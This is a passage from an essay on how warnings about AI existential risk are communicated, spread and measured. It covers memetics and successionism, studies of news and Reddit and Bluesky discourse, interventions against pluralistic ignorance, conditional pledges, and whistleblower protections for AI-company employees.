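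Now suppose the first person had claimed a 90 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. After five quiet years, the listener's credence should fall from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Both warnings can be equally plain about what the speaker fears, but the second depends far more on a date. Soares's advice doesn't require a date, and the title of his book only predicts what happens if someone builds superintelligence. That prediction has no deadline to miss, but nobody can check it in advance.

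Real listeners may not do this arithmetic. They may remember only that someone frightened them and nothing happened, and then even the person who said 3 percent will look foolish. Putting the number in writing helps, because opponents cannot later turn "there is a real chance" into "they said it was certain".

Cautious speakers can lose credibility too. Soares worries about advocates who talk to a member of Congress only about bioweapons, then come back a year later and say everyone is going to die. The member could reasonably ask why they hadn't mentioned it the first time.

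### When a warning becomes an accusation

Geoffrey Miller's call to stigmatise people who work at AI companies began as a reply to Soares's post. Miller thought courage about the technical danger wasn't enough, and people also needed the courage to call those responsible evil. Soares, who was moderating the discussion, let people discuss whether avoiding the word "evil" showed a lack of courage. But he considered the question of whether a particular person was evil a tangent, and thought asking it about AI company employees in general would mainly produce controversy.

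A blunt warning about AI can sound like an accusation against the people who build it. An engineer who is told "This technology will probably kill everyone" may hear "you will probably kill my children". A cautious phrase such as "tail risks" doesn't carry that accusation, which is one reason people use it. Some participants preferred to condemn the work and not the worker, but few employees would find it much more comforting to hear that their work was probably an atrocity.

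Miller argued that moral stigma had helped campaigns against slavery and landmines. A critic replied that a kind vegan wins more converts than one who calls people murderers, and that stigma hadn't stopped the designers of nuclear weapons. Both chose examples that supported their own side. The critic's most useful point was that shaming works best when most of society joins in, and people who condemn AI engineers are still a small minority. Someone who wants to be blunt about the danger can avoid much of this trouble by saying what a company should do next, such as accept an outside test, because a listener can agree to that without admitting wrongdoing.

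### Violence

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack on an AI executive in 2026. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence and intimidation. The article suggests that a technical community focused on extinction raised the alarm too early, and that the attack may have been a foreseeable result.

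A great many people have heard that AI may kill everyone, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. We can't infer from one case how much such warnings raise the risk of violence, or whether this suspect would have found another cause. According to the article, the same body of writing also inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI, so readers have drawn very different conclusions from it. But the risk isn't zero, and a speaker with an audience of millions has to consider how the least stable person in it might react.

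People who give blunt warnings should also explain why violence is wrong and wouldn't work. An attack on one executive would leave the models, the staff and the rival companies in place, and would make peaceful critics look dangerous.

Talking about something other than extinction wouldn't remove the risk. According to Transformer, people in AI safety rebuked the attack, while some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated it. Someone who believes an AI company took their job or harmed their child may be angrier than someone who fears extinction. Job loss and harm to children are also the subjects that did best with the American public.

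## Why do some ideas about AI risk spread, and how could their spread be measured?

Message tests measure how individual readers react to a warning. Whether an idea spreads depends on what those readers tell other people, and people repeat things for many reasons besides believing them.

An idea about AI risk can spread because it is easy to retell. "AI could kill everyone" and "it's just fancy autocomplete" are each four words long, though the arguments behind them are much longer. An idea can also relieve discomfort, as when an anxious parent hears that every generation panics about its new technology. Other ideas flatter the person who repeats them. The economist Tyler Cowen has reportedly suggested that part of the appeal of believing in extinction risk is the feeling of having a secret, high-stakes insight. "I'm too sensible to fall for the hype" similarly flatters a doubter. Terms such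 as "clanker" for an AI system or "doomer" for a worried colleague mainly show which side the speaker is on.

### Do people really copy ideas?

Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by analogy with the gene. He suggested that people copy ideas from one another with occasional changes, and that the versions they copy most become common. Memetics is the study of culture in these terms, and an idea's fitness is its tendency to spread.

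The main objection, pressed by the anthropologist Dan Sperber, is that people rarely copy ideas faithfully. A cell copies a gene almost perfectly, so a useful change can last for many generations, but someone who hears an argument remembers the gist and rebuilds the rest from what they already believe. In a study published in 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked British participants to retell a Native American story, and canoes became boats in the retelling. If every retelling changes an idea, it is hard to say exactly what has spread.

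This objection is weaker for short phrases than for arguments. The phrase "pace the frontier" spread unchanged in 2026, but a headline recast the request behind it as a call for a slowdown.

Explaining an idea's spread by its "fitness" can also become circular. If our only evidence that an idea is fit is that it spread, its fitness doesn't explain why it spread. A researcher can avoid this by measuring the supposed cause first. She could ask strangers to rate 50 claims about AI for how comforting they are, then count how often people repeat each one over the next six months. If the comforting claims spread no faster than the others, comfort doesn't explain why some claims spread more than others.

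### Successionism

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit considers it false and dangerous, but in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* he mostly leaves that argument aside and asks why the view might spread. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. AI puts many people in an uncomfortable position. An engineer may know the arguments that AI is dangerous, work every day to speed it up, and want to think of himself as a good person. Other people dread extinction, feel sad about becoming obsolete, fear ending up on the wrong side of history, or can't reconcile the danger with their belief that progress is good.
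2. It is unpleasant to hold beliefs that conflict, so people welcome a story that removes the conflict.
3. People constantly recombine old ideas. When a combination relieves a common discomfort, more of them keep it and repeat it.
4. The ingredients of successionism are already in circulation. They include the claims that humans are cruel apes, that AIs are our children, that favouring humans over AIs is like racism, and that replacement is inevitable anyway.
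5. Together, these ideas let the engineer see himself as a hero of history instead of a danger to it. Discomfort about AI should therefore favour successionism, especially among people close to the work, and more strongly as powerful AI gets nearer.

Kulveit thinks engineers are less likely to become successionists than to tell themselves that the risk is small or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. Those beliefs relieve the same discomfort that successionism does, so discomfort alone can't explain why someone would choose the more extreme view.

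Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) come close in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk. They argue that doomsday scenarios resemble hype and attract media attention because they are so dramatic. They also criticise the papers' reasoning directly. But a review of the papers' contents can't show that the drama caused the attention.

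A reader of Kulveit's essay wondered whether a very high estimate of doom might itself be comfortable, because further bad news hardly hurts and nobody can blame you for failing. If the same discomfort can lead people to believe "AI should replace us", "AI will kill us" or "AI is nothing to worry about", it doesn't predict much. Another reader thought that many successionists had never felt any fear or sadness about AI. A third, who sympathised with successionism, said he didn't work in AI and so didn't have an engineer's reasons to fool himself. He expected humanity to find some other way to destroy itself, in which case at least the AI might survive. Even if Kulveit is right about the engineers, that doesn't answer this reader's argument.

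Kulveit told Ngo that he had similar concerns about how belief in doom spreads. He also said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of the ideology. This is a good reason to be wary of such explanations, because if they weaken true and false beliefs alike, they can't help us tell which are true.

Researchers could test Kulveit's account, although one commenter complained that people who use the word "memetics" rarely do work that could prove them wrong. They could ask 1,000 AI engineers how uneasy they feel about their work, then ask a year later whether they have come to find it acceptable for AI to replace humans. It would count against Kulveit if calm engineers had adopted this view as often as uneasy ones, or if those who adopted it felt no better afterwards. It would also count against him if the view were no more common inside AI companies than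 among outsiders who had heard the same arguments. The comparison should be with outsiders who have heard the arguments because engineers probably encounter them more often than most people do, and some may simply find them convincing.

### Anti-memes

Other ideas seem unusually hard to pass on. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, uses the term "anti-meme" for an idea that by its nature resists being known. A volunteer organiser at PauseAI has collected possible examples from AI safety. One is that AI doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. The organiser finds that almost every attempt to explain this turns into a conversation about whether AI is conscious. Another is that a treaty to slow AI down wouldn't require any country to slow down alone, yet people keep answering that China would race ahead.

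Before calling an idea an anti-meme, the organiser suggests ruling out three ordinary explanations, which are that the idea is too unimportant to remember, too controversial or too complicated. People usually say so when they find an idea controversial, whereas they tend to agree with an anti-meme, or oddly ignore it, and then carry on as though they had never heard it. An idea can be somewhat controversial and still be an anti-meme, so anyone applying the test has to judge how much of the resistance the ordinary explanations account for.

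The treaty example may fail the test, because someone who mentions China may understand the proposal but doubt that China would keep its word. The consciousness example does better, although people may change the subject to consciousness because they find it more interesting.

Social cost is another explanation to rule out. A person can understand, believe and remember an idea but never repeat it because of how it would sound. Advocates should also be careful with the label, because it lets them treat other people's lack of interest as a sign that the idea is important.

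### A simple model of retelling

Social cost can stop an idea from spreading without changing anyone's mind. We can see this by multiplying three numbers:

R = contacts × chance of understanding × chance of retelling

Here R is the average number of new people who hear the idea from each person who has heard it. Only people who understand the idea retell it, and they have a separate chance of retelling it to each contact.

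The numbers in this example are invented. If each person has 10 contacts, a 0.6 chance of understanding and a 0.15 chance of retelling, R is 0.9 and the idea fades. If the chance of retelling rises to 0.20, R is 1.2 and the idea spreads.

Suppose 1,000 people read an article about AI risk. When R is 0.9, they tell 900 others, who tell 810, and about 350 people hear the idea in the tenth round. When R is 1.2, about 6,200 people hear it in the tenth round. Fear of ridicule could lower R from 1.2 to 0.9 if it silenced one in four of the people who would otherwise mention the idea, since that would cut the chance of retelling from 0.20 to 0.15.

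Even a fading idea can reach a fair number of people. If 1,000 people read the article and R is 0.9, the idea eventually reaches 10,000 people, including those first readers (1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9)).

A garbled version of an idea can also outlast the original. Suppose R is 1.2, but only 80 percent of retellings include the main reason for its conclusion. The accurate version then has an R of 0.96 (1.2 × 0.8), so it fades even as more people talk about the subject.

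People's contacts overlap, so growth slows once most of a group has heard the idea. Some people won't repeat a claim until they have heard it from several others, as in Granovetter's threshold model. A news report can also reach millions of people without any retelling.

In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) estimated a number much like R from real posts, while trying to allow for the effect of the news. They studied talk about DeepSeek R1, a Chinese AI model that dominated the headlines on 27 January 2025, so their results are about a product, not AI risk. They sorted users of the social network Bluesky into 17 groups, recorded who followed whom, and counted users as active for a day after they posted the word "deepseek". They estimated the effect of the news from how often people started posting when nobody they followed had done so.

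At the peak of the discussion, R was 1.81 among activists who favoured AI and 1.08 among activists who opposed it. The news had raised the rate at which people started posting to about 110 times its usual level in both groups. Among geneticists R was 0.74, so most of their talk was a direct response to the news. By the researchers' measure, the geneticists' network was more than twice as well connected as the computer scientists', but each connection passed on less than a quarter as much.

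The figure for the activists who favoured AI is based on only about 70 people who posted. The model also assumes that the extra effect of the news lasted 24 hours, but activity peaked later than that in every group for which the researchers give a figure. If someone posted on the second day because of a newspaper article, the model would probably count the post as retelling, which would make R too high.

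### Counting news stories

News stories are easier to count than conversations. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied which dangers of AI the news covers. They searched a database for English-language stories published by outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They then used the language model GPT-4o to identify the harms in each story and sort them into seven categories. Its categories agreed well with the researchers' own on 300 harms that they had sorted by hand.

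Among American stories that reported some harm, 37 percent mentioned social, economic or environmental harm, and 20 percent mentioned failures or limits of AI safety. Right-leaning American outlets gave the most attention to misuse, which appeared in 43 percent of their stories. This category included complaints that the government was using AI to push a left-wing agenda.

The 20 percent figure doesn't measure how often the news mentions extinction, because the safety category also covers chatbots whose safeguards break easily. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) counted existential risks separately and found them in 6.7 percent of its North American sample and 9.0 percent of its European one. Because the categories differ, these percentages can't be compared directly with the 20 percent figure.

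The most serious source of error is missing articles. Allaham and colleagues downloaded only 31,252 of 178,172, or 17.5 percent, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. If newspapers with paywalls write more about extinction than free sites do, the sample understates how much coverage extinction gets. Counting articles also gives a story nobody read the same weight as one millions shared.

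### Classifying posts with language models

Researchers can use social media to study what some people say to one another, but there are too many posts to read by hand. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026. The posts came from 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or arguing about AI, and from four general communities about AI. They used a language model to judge whether each post was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and whom or what it attacked.

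In the communities devoted to the conflict over AI, 30.0 percent of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 percent in the general ones. In pro-AI communities, 67 percent of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, and in anti-AI communities, 47 percent attacked people who support it. This is good evidence that both sides face abuse. It is weaker evidence about people who warn of extinction, because many of these communities are about AI art, and only about 2 percent of the posts analysed came from a forum called AIDangers.

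The results depend heavily on which model labels the posts. Three researchers read 766 of the posts and judged 15 percent of them toxic. Zhang and colleagues report how eight models scored on the same posts. Those scores imply that GLM-4-32B labelled about 8 percent toxic, GPT-5-mini about 29 percent and GPT-5.4-mini 16 percent. The researchers chose GPT-5.4-mini because it agreed best with the human readers.

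They also left out deleted posts and posts with almost no text, which together made up 61 percent of the posts in the communities devoted to the conflict. Moderators tend to delete the worst abuse, so the true rate of toxicity may be higher. The model didn't process images, so the study missed many of the jokes and pictures that most people mean by "memes".

Other researchers classify stance, meaning whether a post is for or against something. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users respond to new chatbots, used a language model to label posts as positive, neutral or negative about the chatbot they mentioned. The researchers checked the model against human labels on 150 posts, 50 for each label, which a simpler version of the classifier had picked out. A balanced sample like this includes enough examples of a rare opinion, but a good score on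 it can be misleading when that opinion is rare in the full set of posts.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 percent of posts that express worry and 90 percent of posts that don't. If 50 out of 1,000 posts express worry, it flags 45 of them, but also 95 of the other 950. It therefore flags 14 percent of all the posts, when only 5 percent express worry.

A person's stance towards a chatbot is also different from their stance towards AI risk. Someone who calls a new chatbot wonderful may still believe that its successors will kill everyone.

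### Tracking a word such as "doomer"

Counting a word is easier than classifying posts, because a computer can do it without interpreting what the posts mean. No published study appears to have tracked the word "doomer", but Huynh and colleagues counted mentions of five families of AI models on Bluesky from January 2025 to August 2026. Mentions of DeepSeek and Grok rose sharply after a launch or scandal and soon fell back, while mentions of Claude settled at a higher level in early 2026. Word counts can therefore distinguish a brief burst of attention from a lasting change.

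Keyword search is much worse at finding everyone who is discussing a subject. When Zhang and colleagues tried selecting posts by keyword, they kept fewer than a third of the posts sampled from communities devoted to the conflict over AI. People in a forum about AI presumably don't need to name the subject every time they post.

Counting uses of "doomer" would also lump together insults, jokes, complaints about the insult and proud uses of the name. It would treat Amodei's criticism of "doomerism" and his later complaint of being accused of it as the same thing. Vocabulary also changes, so someone tracking "pause" could have missed the employees' letter, which used "pace".

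### Asking people what they have heard

Polls about AI mostly record what people think of it. The most direct way to measure how far arguments about AI danger have spread would be to ask people every year, in the same words, which ones they have heard, but no published survey appears to do this.

Such a survey should include an invented argument, because some people say they have heard of things they haven't. Suppose 30 percent say they have heard a real argument and 12 percent say they have heard the invented one. If 12 percent of the people who haven't heard the real argument also say they have, then about 20 percent have actually heard it, since 20 + 0.12 × 80 is roughly 30. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent, the survey would need about 1,100 people each year.

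### An index with three separate scores

A useful index would report what people believe, what they say, and how accurately they retell arguments. It should never combine the three into one number, because one can rise while another falls.

An outside organisation could measure belief by surveying a random sample anonymously, with the same questions every time. To measure speech, it could ask the same people whether they had told anyone in the past month that they were worried about AI, or that they thought the worry was exaggerated. This counts people instead of posts and includes offline conversations.

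Researchers could measure accuracy by having one participant read an argument and explain it to a second, who would explain it to a third, and so on. In a similar experiment in 2015, Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues passed information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, along chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate, but people passed on their sense of the danger more faithfully than the facts. If arguments about AI spread the same way, many people could end up alarmed or reassured without being able to say why.

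Researchers could score the retellings with a method that Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) developed for another purpose in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to identify the conclusions that guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast drew about AI, and the premises supporting those conclusions. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

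For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the podcast that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. An abridged version of his argument has eight premises, two of which make this comparison. The others include that no complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely and that an existential mistake allows no second chance. A listener who repeats only the comparison would score two out of eight.

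Pessimistic conclusions on the podcast had an average of 5.85 premises, and optimistic ones had 5.47. This small difference should hardly affect how well the arguments survive retelling. If each premise had a 90 percent chance of surviving a retelling, a pessimistic argument of average length would survive intact 54 percent of the time and an optimistic one 56 percent. Unstated premises are probably a bigger problem for both sides, because listeners can't pass on reasons they never heard. Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76 percent of the conclusions.

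Reducing an argument to a slogan loses even more of it. In an appendix to his essay on successionism, Kulveit accepted that humanity might one day want to hand over to AI, but argued that people should first become much wiser. One reader shortened this to "Let our children decide AI". The slogan is easier to repeat and keeps the idea of waiting, but it omits the reason to wait.

Suppose, in an invented example, that over one year belief in serious AI danger stays at 40 percent, the share of people who have told someone they are worried rises from 10 to 20 percent, and the accuracy score falls from 60 to 30. Someone counting posts might report that alarm about AI was spreading fast. The index would show that no more people believed in the danger, but that more were talking about their worries and explaining them less accurately. Researchers should put at least one argument that the danger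 is exaggerated through the same retelling test, to see whether its supporters explain it any more accurately.

### How the figures can mislead

Bots distort counts of posts more than counts of accounts. Suppose 500 people each write one post about AI risk, and someone then sets up 50 automated accounts that write 20 posts each. The number of posts triples to 1,500, but the number of accounts rises only to 550. Counting accounts won't help if the person sets up 5,000 of them, so the index should rely on surveys of people whose identities the researchers have checked.

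A few enthusiastic people can have the same effect as bots. In the Bluesky study, one account in the engineering group wrote 137 posts about DeepSeek. Based on the group's averages, all its members together wrote about 610, so this account produced more than a fifth of them. Someone reading the posts would therefore learn much more about that person's views than about those of engineers in general.

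Platforms also choose which posts their users see. If a platform starts promoting angry posts, mentions of "doomer" may rise without anyone changing their mind. Ranking can also change how many people each retelling reaches. In the invented example, if a typical person's post reached 8 contacts instead of 10, R would fall from 1.2 to 0.96 and a growing idea would start to fade. Outsiders can seldom see how a platform ranks posts, but a sudden change that shows up on one platform and not on others or in surveys may be due to ranking. Allaham and colleagues chose their news database partly to avoid ranking bias, because aggregators such as Google News favour recent stories from popular outlets.

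If people started to care about the index, some would try to game it. Campaigners could tell supporters to mention AI risk to one friend a month so they could truthfully say yes in the survey. Companies and activists could also pay for surveys worded to make worry about AI sound foolish or sensible, whichever suited them. Organisers could reduce this bias by having people from both camps agree on the questions in advance and by publishing the wording with every result.

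The accuracy score is harder to game if the organisers keep changing the arguments and don't announce them beforehand. Campaigners could still raise the score by teaching their supporters to explain the arguments properly, but nobody would need to prevent that.

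## What would make open discussion easier?

If people keep quiet because they think nobody agrees with them, the easiest remedy is to tell them how many people do. An anonymous survey could find the number, and one email could share it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tries this with worry about AI, but researchers have tried it with views on climate change and on women's work in Saudi Arabia, with very different results.

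### Telling people how many others agree

For *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025), Geiger, Köhler and colleagues surveyed 3,653 adults in Brazil, Canada, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Poland and Thailand. Participants chose one of five answers: human activity is mainly responsible for climate change, partly responsible, or not responsible at all; the climate isn't changing; or they don't know. They then guessed what percentage of people in their country would give each answer. The researchers took the true shares from a 2020 YouGov poll, in which between 71 percent (Indonesia) and 88 percent (Brazil) held human activity at least partly responsible.

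In every country the average guess of that share was too low, with the gap ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. People also overestimated how many people in their country deny that the climate is changing. In Mexico, where 2 percent denied it, the average guess was about 11 points too high.

But the average guess stayed above half in all 11 countries. Brazilians guessed about 67 percent when the actual figure was 88 percent, and people's tendency to guess closer to 50 percent could explain that error by itself. They had less of a false sense of being alone to correct than the Americans who thought popular climate policies were unpopular.

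Geiger and colleagues then reminded everyone of their own guess and also showed a randomly chosen half the real figure. Among people who believed in human-caused climate change, those who saw the real figure were slightly more willing to share their opinion with strangers from their own country. The difference was 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 2 in every 100 others. The 90 percent interval ran from −0.02 to 0.11, so the true effect could be zero.

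The message had no clear effect on anything else the researchers measured. Believers became no more willing to change how they lived, gave government action no higher priority, and were no more confident that people in their country could prevent the damage together. Their estimates of how many others would change their lifestyles or wanted the government to act rose by about 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

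A follow-up with 219 Brazilians makes it less likely that participants ignored the figure. Believers who saw the message put the consensus at 73 percent on average, compared with 64 percent among those who didn't. Those who saw it seem to have accepted part of the correction without feeling much freer to speak.

Geiger and colleagues think that even a tiny effect could matter, because each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. That is possible in a group close to a tipping point. But participants answered within minutes of reading the message, and nobody checked whether they later spoke up. The researchers also suspect that some earlier experiments found larger effects because they used invented figures that were more impressive than those from real polls.

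The Saudi experiment had much clearer results. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home, but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. Learning how many agreed made men more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, even though signing up was costly. Four months later, these men's wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

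One likely reason for the difference is that each Saudi man could act on what he learned on his own. A Saudi woman needed the approval of a male guardian, usually her husband or father, before she could work, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*. Someone who learns that most Brazilians share his view of the climate has no similar decision to make.

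The 11-country message described only what people believed, and the effect may also depend on what a message describes. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* reports that Americans vastly underestimated how many others behave in climate-friendly ways and approve of doing so. Correcting these estimates made people more willing to act and more supportive of climate policy, especially if they were sceptical about climate change.

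If a company's staff learn that 60 percent of their colleagues are worried about the dangers of AI, some may feel less alone. But if they also learn that only 5 percent have ever said so in a meeting, they may conclude that silence is normal. An employer who wants people to speak could publish the first figure and suggest a specific way to raise concerns, such as adding an objection to the next release review.

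Another option is to report what experts think. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, which had 10,527 participants, found that telling people about the consensus corrected misperceptions by nearly half a standard deviation. The message raised belief and worry by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and did not directly increase support for public action. AI researchers agree less about extinction risk than climate scientists do about warming, so an honest message would have to report a wide spread of opinion. That might still help by showing that neither worry nor doubt is eccentric.

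### Making caution less awkward

Grace proposes remedies for a different problem, the reluctance to do anything unusual while others are watching. She first suggests that people ask themselves whether they would be embarrassed to express deep concern about AI among their current associates. If they would, part of their calm may come from social pressure, and she thinks they should adjust for it.

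It is hard to know how far to adjust. Grace admits that a calm group may be right, since several people together have more evidence than one, and that embarrassment is sometimes warranted. In a group where everyone is alarmed, people should instead ask whether they would be ashamed to say that they aren't very worried.

Grace's advice for dealing with other people is to practise voicing slightly embarrassing concerns, and to meet concerns that sound wrong with kindness and curiosity instead of laughter. The first person to speak takes most of the embarrassment, and she guesses that going from nobody speaking to one person speaking helps the most. The companion effect in Asch's experiments supports this. But kindness can also be a way to dismiss a warning, as when a manager warmly thanks an engineer for raising it and changes nothing.

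Grace also recommends smaller groups. It is easier for five people than for five hundred to find out that a worry isn't embarrassing, and two people who discover they are both concerned can raise it together. The engineer's team lead could have people discuss the plan in pairs for five minutes, then ask each pair for its biggest doubt. The engineer would then be reporting "our" doubt instead of her own. This takes little effort, but it won't work if her partner decides her pay.

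Organisers of public events could test such ideas, but they tend to measure whether people changed their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, at a Harvard talk, the audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI rose from 50 to 70 percent, with the largest shifts among people who knew least about the subject. An event could make discussion easier without changing that median if it left more people willing to say what they thought.

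Some of Grace's remedies remove the need for courage. If a dean has already made a rule that students must leave the building whenever an alarm sounds, he doesn't look frightened when he enforces it. In one of the films Grace describes, people who had sat through an alarm left quickly when a warden in a vest told them to. A company could decide in advance which test results will stop a project, and give a named person the authority to stop it. A worried engineer would then only have to point out that the plan needs a signature.

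A rule for when to raise the alarm can be badly calibrated, like a dormitory smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast, and the person responsible for raising it may never do so if their bonus depends on releasing the AI system. Grace suggests that individuals also write down in advance what would make them act, so that they at least notice if they are lowering their standards to avoid making a scene.

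People at work can use excuses like Grace's free beer in the car park, such as "the insurers will want a second check". An excuse like that may get the check done, but colleagues won't learn that anyone is worried, so the next person to worry will feel just as alone.

### Pledges that wait for company

A conditional pledge helps people who would speak openly if others did too, but not alone. An organiser sets a target number of signatures and collects them in confidence. If enough people sign, the organiser publishes all the names at once. Otherwise, nobody else learns who signed.

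In one of Granovetter's examples, adapted to an office, 100 worried employees will each speak only after a certain number of colleagues have spoken. That number averages 25, with a standard deviation of 12, and only about four employees ever speak. Suppose an organiser offers them a pledge with a target of 30. Everyone who signs knows that at least 29 others will appear beside them, which is enough for about 63 of the 100, so the pledge succeeds. A target of seven would fail, because only about six employees would be willing to speak alongside six others.

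This arithmetic assumes that all 100 are worried. If only 20 are, a target of 30 won't be reached, and the organiser will learn that fewer people privately shared the worry than expected.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a pledge of this kind about AI, which asks people to promise to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same promise. This may reassure someone who would feel foolish in a crowd of 40, but marching takes more effort than signing. The Free State Project asked American libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 had signed. It reached its target in 2016 and gave people five years to move, but by 2022 it counted only about 6,200 arrivals.

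A conditional open letter largely avoids this problem, because the organiser already has the signatures and signers don't have to do anything more. The main danger is a leak, which could expose employees who expected to be named with 29 others when only two others had signed. A trusted outsider should therefore hold the list. The organiser should also check identities, since false names damaged the pause letter in 2023.

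### What the law protects

None of this helps much if people can lose their jobs for speaking. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of the largest AI models. It forbids them to punish a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company.

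But the Act covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not statements to a newspaper or on social media. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining and addressed the public, so the Act probably would not have protected him, for both reasons. Other employees in California can rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, but that section covers suspected lawbreaking, not a lawful project that someone considers reckless.

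From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, former staff, contractors and job applicants. It covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as well as conduct that plainly breaks it. It also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or there is good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. It doesn't protect people who voice a general fear about where AI is heading, because that isn't information about a breach.

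In Britain, a disclosure can be protected even if no law has been broken. The Employment Rights Act 1996 covers workers who disclose, in the public interest, information that they reasonably believe shows that someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about another part of the same section, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. An employee at Google DeepMind in London who puts the chance of disaster at only 10 percent could argue that a 10 percent chance of death already endangers people, but she would be risking her job on that argument. The Act also sets stricter conditions for telling the press than for telling her employer.

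Company policies could fill some of these gaps. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public after those channels fail.

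That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. The same month, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Such promises can protect people who raise concerns about a plan that is dangerous but legal. However, the company writes the policy, investigates complaints and can change the rules later.

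It is too early to say whether any of these protections have led more people to speak. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports received under SB 53. A low number of reports could mean that there was little to report, that few employees were covered, or that employees didn't trust the process. Even if a law fully protected the engineer from dismissal, her colleagues could still stop asking for her opinion.

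### Judging a claim with or without its implications

Some people keep quiet because they expect listeners to infer more than they said. The 2023 essay *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* explains this with Chris Leong's distinction between decoupling and contextualizing norms. Under decoupling norms, people judge whether a claim is true separately from its implications, and bringing those up looks like dodging the question. Contextualizing norms require the speaker to address the obvious implications, and anyone who ignores them seems careless or evasive.

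The essay's example is the claim that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder, all else equal. Philosophers comparing outcomes would not take this as support for killing old people to save children, but a politician who said it at a press conference would spend the week denying that she supported such killings.

Listeners have good reasons to consider what a statement implies as well as whether it is true. A speaker can create a stereotype out of statements that are literally true, or use a loaded hypothetical to put opponents on the defensive and then claim to be "just asking questions". But considering implications also makes some true and useful things socially risky to say. Someone who says that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a ten-year delay in curing cancer may only be comparing two outcomes, but a patient's family may hear a proposal to delay the cure.

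In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. Many readers thought he was recommending nuclear war. One commenter on the essay thought that most people can't keep a complicated conditional in mind, so they replace it with a simpler sentence. Another disagreed, saying that most smart people would have found that passage if they had spent five minutes looking for the one most likely to be misread. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky's defenders were also adding context, since the sentence didn't mention deterrence.

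The second participant's advice is the most practical. A speaker can find the sentence most likely to be misread and say what it does not propose. "I'm comparing outcomes, and I don't want to delay any cancer trial" is a disclaimer, but unlike "I'm not against technology", it tells listeners something about the proposal. Listeners can help by asking "are you suggesting that we do that?" before they object. A hostile editor can still cut the disclaimer, so complicated arguments are safer in a long article than in a social media post.

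### Stating a view without debating it

People also avoid the subject because saying what they think can start a long argument. A norm that allowed short answers would help. The safety researcher on the long flight could say, "I work on AI safety, and I think there's a serious chance that this ends very badly, but I'd rather not get into it today." Her neighbour would learn what she thinks, and she wouldn't have to discuss it further.

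This may sound rude, and some people would abuse it. Someone who makes a startling claim, lets others write careful replies and ignores every reply has wasted their time. A sensible rule is that the more people ask of others, the more fully they should defend their claims. A passenger making conversation need hardly defend a remark, while a speaker at a conference should take questions. Someone who wants a law passed, a budget approved or a colleague's project stopped should expect to answer objections at length, or find someone who will. The same applies to someone who doubts the dangers and wants a safety team closed.

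### One word for two kinds of limit

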